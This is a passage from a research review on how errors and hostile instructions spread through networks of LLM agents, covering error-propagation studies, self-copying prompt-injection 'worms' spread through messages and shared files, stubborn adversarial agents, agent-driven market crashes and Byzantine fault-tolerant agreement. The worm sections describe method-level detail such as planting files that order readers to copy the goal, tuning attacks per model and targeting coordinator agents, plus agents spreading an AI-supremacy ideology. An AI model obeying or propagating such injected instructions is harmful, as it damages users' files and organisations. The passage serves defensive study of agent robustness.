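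The researchers tested whether the amplification ratio predicts success, using a regression that also included the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and other features of the team. The ratio had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), but it did interact with the single agent's success rate (p = 0.022). A higher ratio went with worse results on tasks that a single agent already did well. This interaction remained significant when the researchers allowed for the grouping of results by task set (p = 0.030), though some of their other findings did not.

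The lack of a main effect is not strong evidence that spreading errors are harmless. The researchers used one value of the ratio for each team design across all task sets, so a regression can hardly separate the ratio's effect from the effects of other differences between the few designs, such as the number of messages or the share of repeated work. Kim and colleagues conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between designs better than the spread of errors does.

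Overhead is probably also why catching factual errors raised overall success so little. A team with a coordinator used nearly four times as many turns as a single agent, so each agent had less of the budget left for its own reasoning. Relative to a single agent, the coordinator raised success by 81 percent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but halved it on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. An average over both kinds of task is therefore poor evidence of whether communication corrected mistakes on either.

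The other experiments' results also depend on which outcome the researchers measured. A codeword can reach 92 percent of a chain without doing any damage, and a false claim can persuade one agent without reaching the finished work. Shen and colleagues counted only changed answers, so they would not have counted a mistake that made five agents waver but did not change the answer. Some of the apparent disagreement between the studies would have disappeared if the researchers had all measured the same outcome.

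### Whether newer models behave differently

By 2025 there were already signs that better models do not solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues gave an agent a role that told it to introduce subtle errors, performance fell by 11.4 percent on GPT-3.5 and 18.2 percent on GPT-4o. The stronger model was better at following the instruction. When the researchers corrupted the messages directly, the loss was about the same, 12.1 percent on GPT-3.5 and 11.3 percent on GPT-4o.

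Kim and colleagues later ran their teams on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but only on web-research tasks. Teams that used peer debate or a coordinator beat the single agent on all three models. Agents working separately did worse than a single agent on GPT-5.2, with a success rate of 35 percent compared with 45 percent, but slightly better on both Gemini models. The advantage of communication therefore carried over to all three models, but the penalty for working separately carried over only to GPT-5.2.

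*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests more closely how a single mistake spreads. The researchers ran six kinds of workflow, including a sequence, a vote, a hierarchy and a mesh, on three open Qwen models. The models are recent, but even the largest, with 122 billion parameters, is well short of the strongest available. Teams of agents answered questions that require facts from several documents, and the researchers inserted an error into either one agent's input or the input all agents shared.

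Yu and colleagues found that giving one otherwise sound agent a single false input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over the workflows. The losses in Huang and colleagues' chains were much larger, but the difference can't be attributed to the models, because Huang and colleagues used a faulty agent that could make errors in every message.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would travel. They measured how much changing each agent's input changed its output, then combined these measurements along the links of the workflow. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effect on the final output. A method that predicted this effect directly from the original error had a correlation of 0.47. A team's vulnerability thus depends both on how its agents are connected and on how each agent handles its input, which is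 consistent with the formula for R. The correlation for Yu and colleagues' method ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas.

The same measurements help find where a fault began. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most identified the true source 43 percent of the time. Subtracting the change each agent had inherited from earlier agents raised this to 77 percent. The agent that looks most wrong is often one that worked sensibly from bad input, like the tester in the pandas example.

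The ranking of team structures changes again when messages are damaged. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with the messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs, so that some never arrived and others arrived late, incomplete or corrupted. Flat teams still completed 53.0 percent of their tasks, compared with 3.3 percent for sequences and 3.2 percent for hierarchies, which had done best in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

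Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from cases where a fault affected the handoff of evidence to the agent that would verify it or decide. When that message never arrived, flat teams succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the others. When the fault affected an earlier instruction or a tool's result, the difference was less than 0.7 points. In a flat team, the deciding agent could often get the same evidence by another route. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' hierarchies did well because their judges had another answer to turn to. In both cases, a second source at the point of decision protected the team, and knowing whether a team is flat or hierarchical doesn't reliably show whether it has one.

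The faults in Zhou and colleagues' experiment mostly removed or damaged true information, so their results make extra links look better than an experiment with convincing falsehoods would. Some of the damage did resemble a falsehood. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and this rose to 76.2 percent when part of a message was missing. Unlike an agent that receives nothing, an agent that receives an incomplete report that seems complete has no obvious reason to ask again.

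Changing the model helped much less than changing the workflow. Of the tasks that failed under the same faults, switching to a flat team fixed 19.3 to 27.0 percent, while switching to another model fixed 0.2 to 4.5 percent. The comparison covered only three model configurations, so a much stronger model might do better, though it still couldn't use evidence that never reached it.

Hierarchies can lose true information even when every message arrives. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 600 records of AI research agents at work and estimated that a single search result has a 57 percent chance of surviving one round of summary. By that estimate, a finding that passes through two summaries survives 33 percent of the time. Some of the loss is probably good judgement, because the paper counted a result as lost if the agent's next turn did not mention it, and many search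 results are not worth mentioning.

He also gives a reason to accept the loss. The top agent keeps its record for the whole task, so an error in it stays there, while an error in a temporary worker's record disappears with the worker. A top agent that reads all 400 findings has 400 chances to take in an error, but if 20 workers each summarise 20 findings, it reads only 20 reports. This protects the top agent only if the summaries don't concentrate the errors, and a worker that misreads its material can still report a false conclusion.

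None of this helps much when every agent starts from the same false information. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, an error in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, several times the effect of the same kind of error in one agent's input. The largest model was the most accurate to begin with, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points. The mesh's agents had many links through which to correct one another, but they had all read the same error, and on the 14-billion-parameter model the mesh's accuracy fell from 38 percent to 8. A workflow with rounds of feedback fell only from 34 percent to 28 on the same model.

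## Does a compromised agent spread further than a mistaken one?

A mistake spreads when other agents rely on it. A hostile instruction can spread the same way, but it has three further advantages. It can include an order to pass it on, the attacker can choose where it enters the network, and a compromised agent has little reason to correct itself when another agent shows that it is wrong. In laboratory tests, such instructions have reached most of a network with some models and did not spread with others. The researchers did not plant ordinary mistakes in the same networks, so their results don't show how much further a hostile instruction spreads than a mistake.

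Suppose an attacker had written the note about version 2 of pandas in the six agents' shared file. If the note contains only the false requirement, it affects the work that depends on that requirement and probably spreads no further. If it also tells each reader to copy it into every document that reader writes, the next report can carry it outside the project. Each affected agent then sends the claim more often, but a request to copy a software requirement into unrelated documents looks odd and may make receivers less likely to adopt the claim, so the instruction helps the attacker only if enough agents follow it.

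In Xie and colleagues' star-shaped teams, a falsehood spread much further when it started with the coordinator than when it started with a worker. An attacker who can reach the coordinator will start there, while a mistake usually starts with a worker because most agents are workers.

The agent that misread the old document should correct its note once another agent points to the customer's requirements, but a compromised agent may restore the false note after every correction.

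*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes two 2024 experiments which showed that instructions could spread from agent to agent. In Agent Smith, a single doctored image spread through paired conversations to almost all of a simulated population of up to a million agents. In Prompt Infection, agents within one system passed a text instruction to one another like a virus.

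### How often one agent passes an instruction to the next

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how instructions spread from one agent to the next. They told one agent to take some action, ranging from creating an advertisement to deleting a user's files, and to pass the instruction on. That agent exchanged messages with a second agent, and then both lost all memory of the conversation except what they had written in their own files. The researchers counted the second agent as infected if it took the action and recorded the instruction to pass it on. They then paired the newly infected agents with fresh ones.

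| Agent passing the instruction on | New agent infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Receiver did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| A later agent that stored it with its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| A later agent that stored it in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88 percent of the later agents had stored the instruction with their standing instructions, so roughly half of all later contacts succeeded. The success rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed nearly constant. Many of the failures were due to lapses rather than suspicion. Agents that had stored the instruction in an ordinary file often overlooked it at the next meeting, and agents with a coding task tended to focus on the task and not pass the instruction on.

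The reproduction number exceeds one when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that a contact infects the other agent. Each infected agent must therefore meet more than two others at a success rate of 50 percent, and at least six at 17 percent.

Wang and Saxena applied the same rule to published tests of hidden instructions. In one benchmark, the instructions succeeded in 10.7 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model. Since 1 / 0.107 is about 9.3, ten readers per message would be enough for compromise to grow on average. Even so, one compromised agent would have only a 14 percent chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out, though the chance rises to 85 percent with twenty readers. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instructions in 29.6 percent of attempts, so four readers would be enough for growth.

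The benchmark measured how often agents followed a hidden instruction, not how often they passed it on, so 10.7 percent is an upper limit on the rate of spread in those conditions. If only half of the agents that followed the instruction passed it on, growth would require 19 readers instead of ten.

Differences between models affect spread at least as much as the number of readers does. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had refined their instructions to work on those two. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would not act as the first agent, and instead deleted the instruction from its own files and warned its partner. If half the agents in a network behaved like Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average p would halve, and each infected agent would have to meet twice as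 many others to infect the same number.

Resistance also depends on what the instruction asks for. In a second experiment, with teams of six coding agents, one agent tried to convert the others to an ideology of AI supremacy. It succeeded with DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A harmless enthusiasm for whales spread even among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. When the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary, far fewer agents adopted either idea.

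Over longer chains, the message often changed. Agents retold an ideology in their own words, and sometimes they kept passing messages on after the original belief had faded. An attacker who wants a particular outcome therefore needs the message to keep its content as it spreads.

### Spread through shared files

The agents in those experiments talked to each other directly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), each person has a private assistant, and the assistants never talk to each other. They only read and write files that their users exchange, such as reports and handover notes. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people and planted one hostile file in each group. All the assistants ran on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for personal agents.

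| Model | Assistants that adopted the attacker's goal | Runs that reached a second hop | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Chance of adopting the goal after reading an affected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

Most assistants that read a file containing the goal adopted it, even on the most resistant model. The spread was limited mainly because only 18 to 55 percent of the files that unaffected assistants read, depending on the model, contained the goal. This was partly because affected assistants often left the goal out of what they wrote.

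Three larger simulated groups each had 30 people and three hostile files. The goal reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 percent of those on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants affected early on passed it to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but the spread was uneven. More than half of the affected assistants passed it to nobody, and the most active fifth caused 69 percent of the spread.

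Well-connected assistants generally encountered the goal earlier, but among assistants that had carried out at least five tasks, 93 percent of the well-connected ones and 92 percent of the others eventually adopted it. An assistant's position in the network also affected how much it spread the goal, since the three assistants that spread it most were each the most widely read in their group. The simulations ensured that the goal could reach every assistant, and none of the networks had a dominant hub. In a real organisation with isolated teams, position might well determine whether an assistant encounters the goal at all.

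Files also make correction harder, because repairing an assistant doesn't repair what it has already written. In one run on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file went on affecting new readers for 41 time steps and directly or indirectly accounted for 22 of the 30 affected assistants. In another run, the first assistant to read a hostile file never adopted the goal, but three later readers did. Those three and the assistants they went on to affect made up 25 of the 28 cases. An ordinary false statement in a widely read report could persist in the same way.

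The main results depend on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the full instruction each time an assistant passed it on. The researchers tested only DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that service. In that test, 21 percent of assistants adopted both the goal and the direction to spread it, and only 12 percent of runs reached a third hop, usually because assistants that held the instruction left it out of the files they wrote. They omitted it from 32 percent of files at the first hop and about 65 percent at the next two. By comparison, He estimated that a search result has a 43 percent chance of disappearing in one round of summary. These figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that a goal accompanied by a direction to spread it doesn't necessarily survive better than an ordinary finding.

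The attacker can compensate by testing and refining the instruction. The researchers refined a separate instruction for each model, which took 109 trial runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop. They expect more searching would have raised this figure, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna, but they did not test that. They also did not try the strongest models available. Nobody refines an honest mistake to make it spread, so the rates for hostile instructions partly reflect the attacker's effort.

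### Repeated attempts and occasional clean-up

An attacker can also make a compromised agent try again after a refusal. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials with unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. A trial succeeded only if the receiving agent stored the instruction permanently, carried out the attacker's command after a restart and then sent the instruction on. Across five models, about 46 percent of trials succeeded on the first attempt, and 63 percent succeeded within three attempts.

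The researchers then used these rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each meeting five others per cycle, while their owners found and cleaned some of the infected ones. Early on, each infected agent becomes 1 + 5p infected agents per cycle, where p is the success rate, and owners then clean a share c of them. The outbreak therefore dies out only if (1 + 5p) × (1 − c) is less than one. At Kimi-K2.5's 40 percent success rate, the number of infected agents triples each cycle before clean-up, so owners would have to clean more than two thirds of them per cycle.

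| Model | Success after one attempt | Success after up to three | Projected share infected if owners clean half per cycle | Share they must clean per cycle to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 58% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 56% | 80% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 48% | 74% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 48% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 37% | 67% |

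If owners clean only 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, the share of agents infected is projected to settle at 95 to 97 percent for all five models. At that cleaning rate, a better model slows the spread but barely changes the final share.

Nobody has observed an outbreak like this. The projection assumes that any agent can meet any other, that a cleaned agent can be reinfected by the same instruction immediately, and that success rates from a quiet test channel apply to busy ones. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, because other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people might notice the odd requests. Cleaning half the infected agents per cycle is a reasonable goal if a cycle of five meetings per agent takes a week, but not if it takes a minute.

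In 90 further trials testing whether agents recover by themselves, the stored instruction was still there after five restarts every time. Mistakes in an agent's permanent files might last just as long, since the agents in these trials had no new evidence and nobody challenged them. When Papadopoulos and colleagues had warned an agent about ideas that spread themselves, it almost never adopted the instruction, and in many cases it persuaded its infected partner to delete it. So a compromised agent can be corrected, at least by an agent that knows what to look for.

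### An agent that never changes its mind

An attacker can mislead other agents without an instruction that copies itself. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied a single compromised agent that keeps arguing for the wrong answer. The other agents still follow their own instructions, so if they accept the answer, they are misinformed rather than compromised.

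The study uses a model that sociologists developed for human groups. Each agent's view is a number, here the probability it gives to the attacker's answer. In every round, an agent combines its first view, its current view and a weighted average of the views around it. The model is easier to follow without the separate weight on the current view. Suppose that:

- every honest agent starts at 0 and always keeps weight s on that first view;
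- the attacker stays at 1;
- each honest agent gives the attacker weight w in the average, and the honest agents (itself included) weight 1 − w.

If the honest agents settle at x, then x must equal (1 − s) × (w + (1 − w)x), which gives

x = (1 − s)w / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − w))

| Weight on first view, s | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
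| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

When the honest agents have no attachment to their first view (s = 0), they eventually accept the attacker's answer completely, however small the weight w they give the attacker. Each round moves them a fraction w of the remaining distance, and nothing pulls them back. With even a small attachment, such as s = 0.2, and w at 0.1, they settle only about 29% of the way from their first view to the attacker's answer.

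In the same model, this attacker moves the group further than an honest but mistaken agent does, because the attacker never revises its view. In a group of ten, suppose each agent gives every member's view, including its own, a weight of 0.1. One agent starts at 1 by mistake, the other nine start at 0, and all ten are willing to revise. If s is 0, everyone moves to the average, 0.1, after one round and stays there. If s is 0.2, the other nine settle at 0.08. If the mistaken agent is replaced with one that never revises, the other nine settle at 1 when s is 0 and at 0.29 when s is 0.2.

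How far an error spreads depends on whether the agent refuses to revise it, not on the agent's motive. An honest agent may hold to a false statement in its standing instructions just as firmly as a compromised one would, which could help explain why falsehoods that Xie and colleagues planted there spread so widely.

The difference grows over time. With w at 0.1, the honest agents reach 0.27 after three rounds of discussion if s is 0, and 0.18 if s is 0.2. After ten rounds, they reach 0.65 and 0.28. Limiting the number of rounds therefore protects agreeable agents more than stubborn ones. If the attacker leaves after the views have settled, agents with s at 0.2 drift back towards 0, but agents with s at 0 keep the attacker's answer because they give no weight to their original view. Banerjee and Moghaddas similarly found that their agents kept a belief after its committed supporters had gone.

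An attacker's influence also depends on its position in the network. With s and w both at 0.2, an attacker at the hub of a star brings every outer agent to 0.80, because they hear nobody else. An attacker in a full mesh brings the others to 0.44. If the attacker is one of the star's outer agents, the hub settles at 0.33 and the remaining agents at 0.26. Adding honest agents weakens an attacker in the mesh or at the edge of the star, as long as each agent divides its attention equally, but it doesn't weaken an attacker at the hub.

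Abedini and colleagues report that the full model closely matched discussions among agents from several families of language model, in both star and full-mesh networks. However, the model treats persuasion as a steady pull, regardless of the quality of the arguments. An honest agent should stop moving towards the attacker once it finds proof of the correct answer, but the model can't represent this.

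### How honest agents amplify a false post

Agents can also spread harm by reacting sensibly to something false. In the pandas example, a later reader finds a note, a program and a test report that all agree, but all three depend on the same false line. The team's honest work has made the falsehood look better supported, even though no agent has adopted a hostile instruction.

Wang and Saxena gave three models 300 shares in a company and one unsourced report that the company was under investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in all of them, nearly always the whole position. They then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents decided as these models had. The false report alone lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6 percent, and the market crashed in every run.

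Much of that fall probably came from agents reading the same headline, not from agents influencing one another. GPT-5.6 Luna agents never traded on price changes alone, yet they caused as deep a fall as DeepSeek agents, which did trade that way. Timing also mattered, because all the agents acted within the same four minutes. When each DeepSeek agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 percent of runs, although 600 still did in 97 percent.

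A test without any false report shows more clearly how agents influence one another. An outside seller pushed the price down by 9.2 percent, and it soon recovered. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the fall reached 17.3 percent, because they sold as their losses grew and each sale lowered the price that the others saw. The agents affected one another through the price, without ever exchanging a message. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the fall stayed at 9.2 percent. These figures apply to a thinly traded stock, and a deeper market would need more agents to produce the same effect.

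Older automated traders have reacted this way to real hoaxes. In 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, automated systems traded on it, and American share values fell by $136 billion within minutes. When the researchers showed the models that post with one name changed, DeepSeek sold in 99 percent of decisions and Gemini in 96 percent. Across that post and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, usually on the grounds that the news needed confirmation. But all three models sold every time on the fake press release that briefly cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in 2000, perhaps because it looked like an official source.

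Removing compromised agents can't stop this kind of spread, because the agents doing the damage are honest.

### Attempts in deployed systems

The evidence from real networks of AI agents is mostly of attempts to spread compromise. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count by Riegler and Gautam of 506 posts with hidden instructions for AI readers, all of which appeared within 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the instructions or passed anything on. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined activity on Moltbook and found several attempts at self-spreading ideas, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

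Their tests on a simulated copy of the site suggest why. Instructions produced by the methods that had worked in direct conversation failed to spread there. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the instructions' effect. An attacker on such a site also has little need for self-copying instructions, since any post can reach any agent and flooding the site with posts is easier.

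OpenAI reported in September 2026 that while it was training its models to resist attacks, instructions emerged that copied themselves into emails, files and chains of Slack messages. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the company saw no effect outside simulated tools, so this is a laboratory result. But it shows that such instructions can arise in a developer's own training, without an outside attacker.

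The lack of a successful outbreak on Moltbook is only weak evidence about private networks. Researchers can read a public site, but an instruction that moves between assistants through a company's internal reports would leave traces in files and memories that outsiders never see.

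## How much redundancy is needed when agents share models and sources?

A team can protect itself against a compromised agent by giving several agents the same job and comparing their results. How many agents it needs depends on what the compromised ones can do and how often the uncompromised ones make the same mistake.

### Agreement when some agents lie

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants, but some of the generals may be traitors, who can tell different people different things. A sound procedure has to meet two conditions:

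1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

With three generals and one traitor, no procedure meets both. Suppose agent A tells B and C which version of pandas to use, and B and C then compare what they heard. There are two cases to consider:

- A is honest and tells both of them "version 1". C is compromised and tells B that A said "version 2".
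- A is compromised and tells B "version 1" but C "version 2". C honestly tells B that A said "version 2".

B receives the same messages in both cases, so it must act the same way in both. When A is honest, the second condition requires B to use version 1, so B must also use version 1 when A is the liar. By the same reasoning, C must always do what A told it directly, which means using version 2 when A is the liar. B and C, the two honest agents, then write code for different versions, which breaks the first condition.

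Four agents can tolerate one liar. A sends a value to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three values. If D lies, B and C still have two true copies against one false one. If A lies, the other three all have the same three values, so they make the same choice, using an agreed default if all three values differ. In general, tolerating f liars requires at least 3f + 1 agents, so a team of six can tolerate one liar and a team of seven can tolerate two. The number of messages rises steeply, with the last round of the procedure taking 6 messages with four agents, 120 with seven and 3,024 with ten.

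The limit disappears if agents can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge. B and C can then show each other A's two contradictory orders, conclude that A lied, and fall back on the same default. Signing a message takes software little computation, so AI agents can meet this condition more easily than generals could. A shared file gives similar protection, since every agent that opens it sees the same text. But a file can change between reads, and Lamport and colleagues note that even an honest source can give two readers different values when that happens.

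### How many links agreement requires

Lamport and colleagues' procedure needs a direct link between every pair of agents when messages are unsigned and the team has only 3f + 1 agents, the minimum for tolerating f faulty ones. With signed messages, honest agents only need to be able to reach each other directly or through other honest agents.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives the corresponding rule for agents that always send the same message to all their neighbours. The rule depends on the network's connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. No removal can split a full mesh, so its connectivity is defined as one less than the number of agents. Honest agents have a way to agree despite f liars if connectivity is at least 2f + 1, but at 2f or less the liars can prevent agreement.

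| Shape, six agents | Connectivity | Liars it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 0 |
| Star | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 2 | 0 |
| Ring with extra links | 4 | 1 |
| Full mesh | 5 | 2 |

A ring network fails because a report can reach a distant agent by only two routes. If the two versions differ, the agent can't tell which one was altered.

### Discarding extreme values

The procedures behind that table require agents to know the layout of the network. LeBlanc and colleagues also studied a simpler rule for agents that exchange numbers, such as estimates or probabilities, and know only their own neighbours. Each agent discards the f highest of the values above its own and the f lowest of the values below its own. If either side has fewer than f values, the agent discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

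Suppose an agent holds 0.2, has neighbours at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and allows for one liar. It discards 0 and 1 and moves to 0.25. Without the filter, it would move to 0.33. In the earlier example, nine agents started at 0 and one attacker stayed at 1, and plain averaging eventually moved all nine to 1. With the filter, they discard the attacker's value in every round and stay at 0.

The filter guarantees only that honest agents stay within the range of their starting values. If one honest agent had started at 1 by mistake, that range would already include the wrong answer. In a simulation with 14 nodes, LeBlanc and colleagues made the most connected node malicious. With the filter, it could not pull the others outside their original range, but it could still choose where within that range they settled.

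The filter can also stop honest agents from agreeing. For example, eight honest agents could be split into two groups of four, with each agent linked to the three others in its own group and to two in the other. One group starts at 0 and the other at 1. If the agents allow for two liars, each discards both values from the other group, so no agent ever changes its value. This happens even though the network's connectivity is 5, which is enough for two liars by the earlier rule.

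LeBlanc and colleagues therefore replace connectivity with a stricter measure. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The filter is sure to work if the network is (2f + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than f liars among its neighbours. That level of robustness requires every agent to have at least 2f + 1 neighbours. Adding links never makes a network less robust.

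This conflicts with the advice to remove links from a network so that false claims die out. In the earlier example with the most credulous agents, the reproduction number stayed below one only if each agent had 12 links or fewer, but a guarantee against six lying neighbours requires at least 13 links per agent.

The spread formula applies to agents that may adopt a claim each time they hear it. A single outlying value does not affect an agent that filters, however many links the agent has. Cutting links therefore suits agents that act on the first report they receive, while those that wait and compare reports do better with more links.

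### Tests with language models

Agents usually exchange text, which they can't sort from lowest to highest, so they need some other way to decide what to discard.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents can tolerate far more malicious members than the one-third limit allows. With six of seven agents "malicious", the group answered 70 to 90 percent of maths problems correctly. But the malicious agents were weaker models trying to answer correctly, whereas the limit applies to agents that lie as cleverly as possible. Before any discussion, 63 to 71 percent of the seven agents' answers were already correct, so more than half of the malicious agents' answers must have been correct. Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers had picked to separate strong models from weak ones.

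On a safety-assessment task, final accuracy was 94 percent when the one strong model was the hub of a star network and 34 percent when a weak model was the hub.

Zheng and colleagues then proposed that agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this method against adversaries that always claimed complete confidence. In a team of four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three such adversaries, each honest agent started with the right answer to every competition maths problem, but the majority of honest agents ended up right on 10 percent of them.

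Lee and colleagues proposed a method closer to LeBlanc's filter. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to f of those it scores below its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer after reading the rest. In the same test, the honest majority was right on 93.3 percent of problems, far better than 10 percent. But a simple vote on the first answers would have scored 100 percent, because the four honest agents already formed a majority of the seven. The six rounds of discussion also took 91 model calls, while the vote would have needed only 7.

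Discussion helped more when agents had something to learn. In teams of small open models working on a standard set of maths problems, average accuracy rose from about 56 to 62 percent, and the weaker honest agents improved most. However, the adversaries sent a weak model's answers, which are easier to reject than a well-argued falsehood. Every network tested met the robustness condition the method requires, so the results don't show how much that condition matters.

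Language models may not be the right tool for running the agreement procedure itself. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent preferred one number to another, and all of them could talk to each other. Even with no liars present, only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with sixteen. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent, so stronger models might do much better. Merely telling the Qwen3-14B agents that liars might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

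When Berdoz and colleagues added agents that actually lied, the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom agreed on an invalid number. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes another way to cause delay. If one leader proposes an answer in each round, several compromised leaders in a row can hold up the decision.

If no agent lies, a short program that picks the lowest number would succeed every time. So it makes sense to use the models only to produce answers, and to have ordinary software exchange and count them.

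### When honest agents share a mistake

A team can follow any of these procedures correctly and still agree on something false. The second condition of the generals' problem requires this when an honest commander is mistaken. The agent that misread the old document about pandas was honest and told everyone the same thing, so a perfect procedure would lead all six agents to use version 2. Endsley and Jones warned about this kind of shared wrong picture.

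Lamport and colleagues wrote that their solution can only ensure that all the computers in a system use the same input, and that an important input should come from several devices. A missile-defence system, for example, needs several radars as well as several computers.

The number f also has to include every agent that fails at the same time. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of compromising any one agent, and a team of seven can tolerate two compromised agents. If the agents fail independently, three or more fail only 2.6 percent of the time. If they all run the same model, read the same hostile file and fail together, the team fails 10 percent of the time, as often as a single agent would.

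### What an extra report is worth

Between these extremes, agents share some of their errors. Let c be the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong together.

The average of n independent errors, each with variance v, has variance v / n. If the errors are correlated, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)c. The n reports are therefore as informative as

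m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones.

| Average correlation c | 3 reports | 9 reports | 17 reports | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 17 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At c = 0.3, seventeen reports are worth about three independent ones. In the earlier voting example, this would cut the majority's accuracy from 90 to 72 percent. The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for votes, but the loss is clearly large.

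The last column matters most for a designer. As the number of reports grows, the number of independent reports they are worth approaches 1 / c and never exceeds it. To get the equivalent of five independent reports, a team needs nine agents at c = 0.1 and seventeen at c = 0.15. At c = 0.2, no number of agents is enough. A team can get the equivalent of seventeen independent reports only if c is below 1/17, or about 0.06.

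### How often different models make the same mistake

A natural way to lower c is to use models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main tests, the models judged how short texts relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In a further test, they chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for 21 judges, made up of different models and prompts, that checked labels for products in online shops. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

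| Task | Reports | Average correlation | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relating short texts, three datasets | 9 | 0.33 to 0.39 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Choosing the better response | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Checking product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

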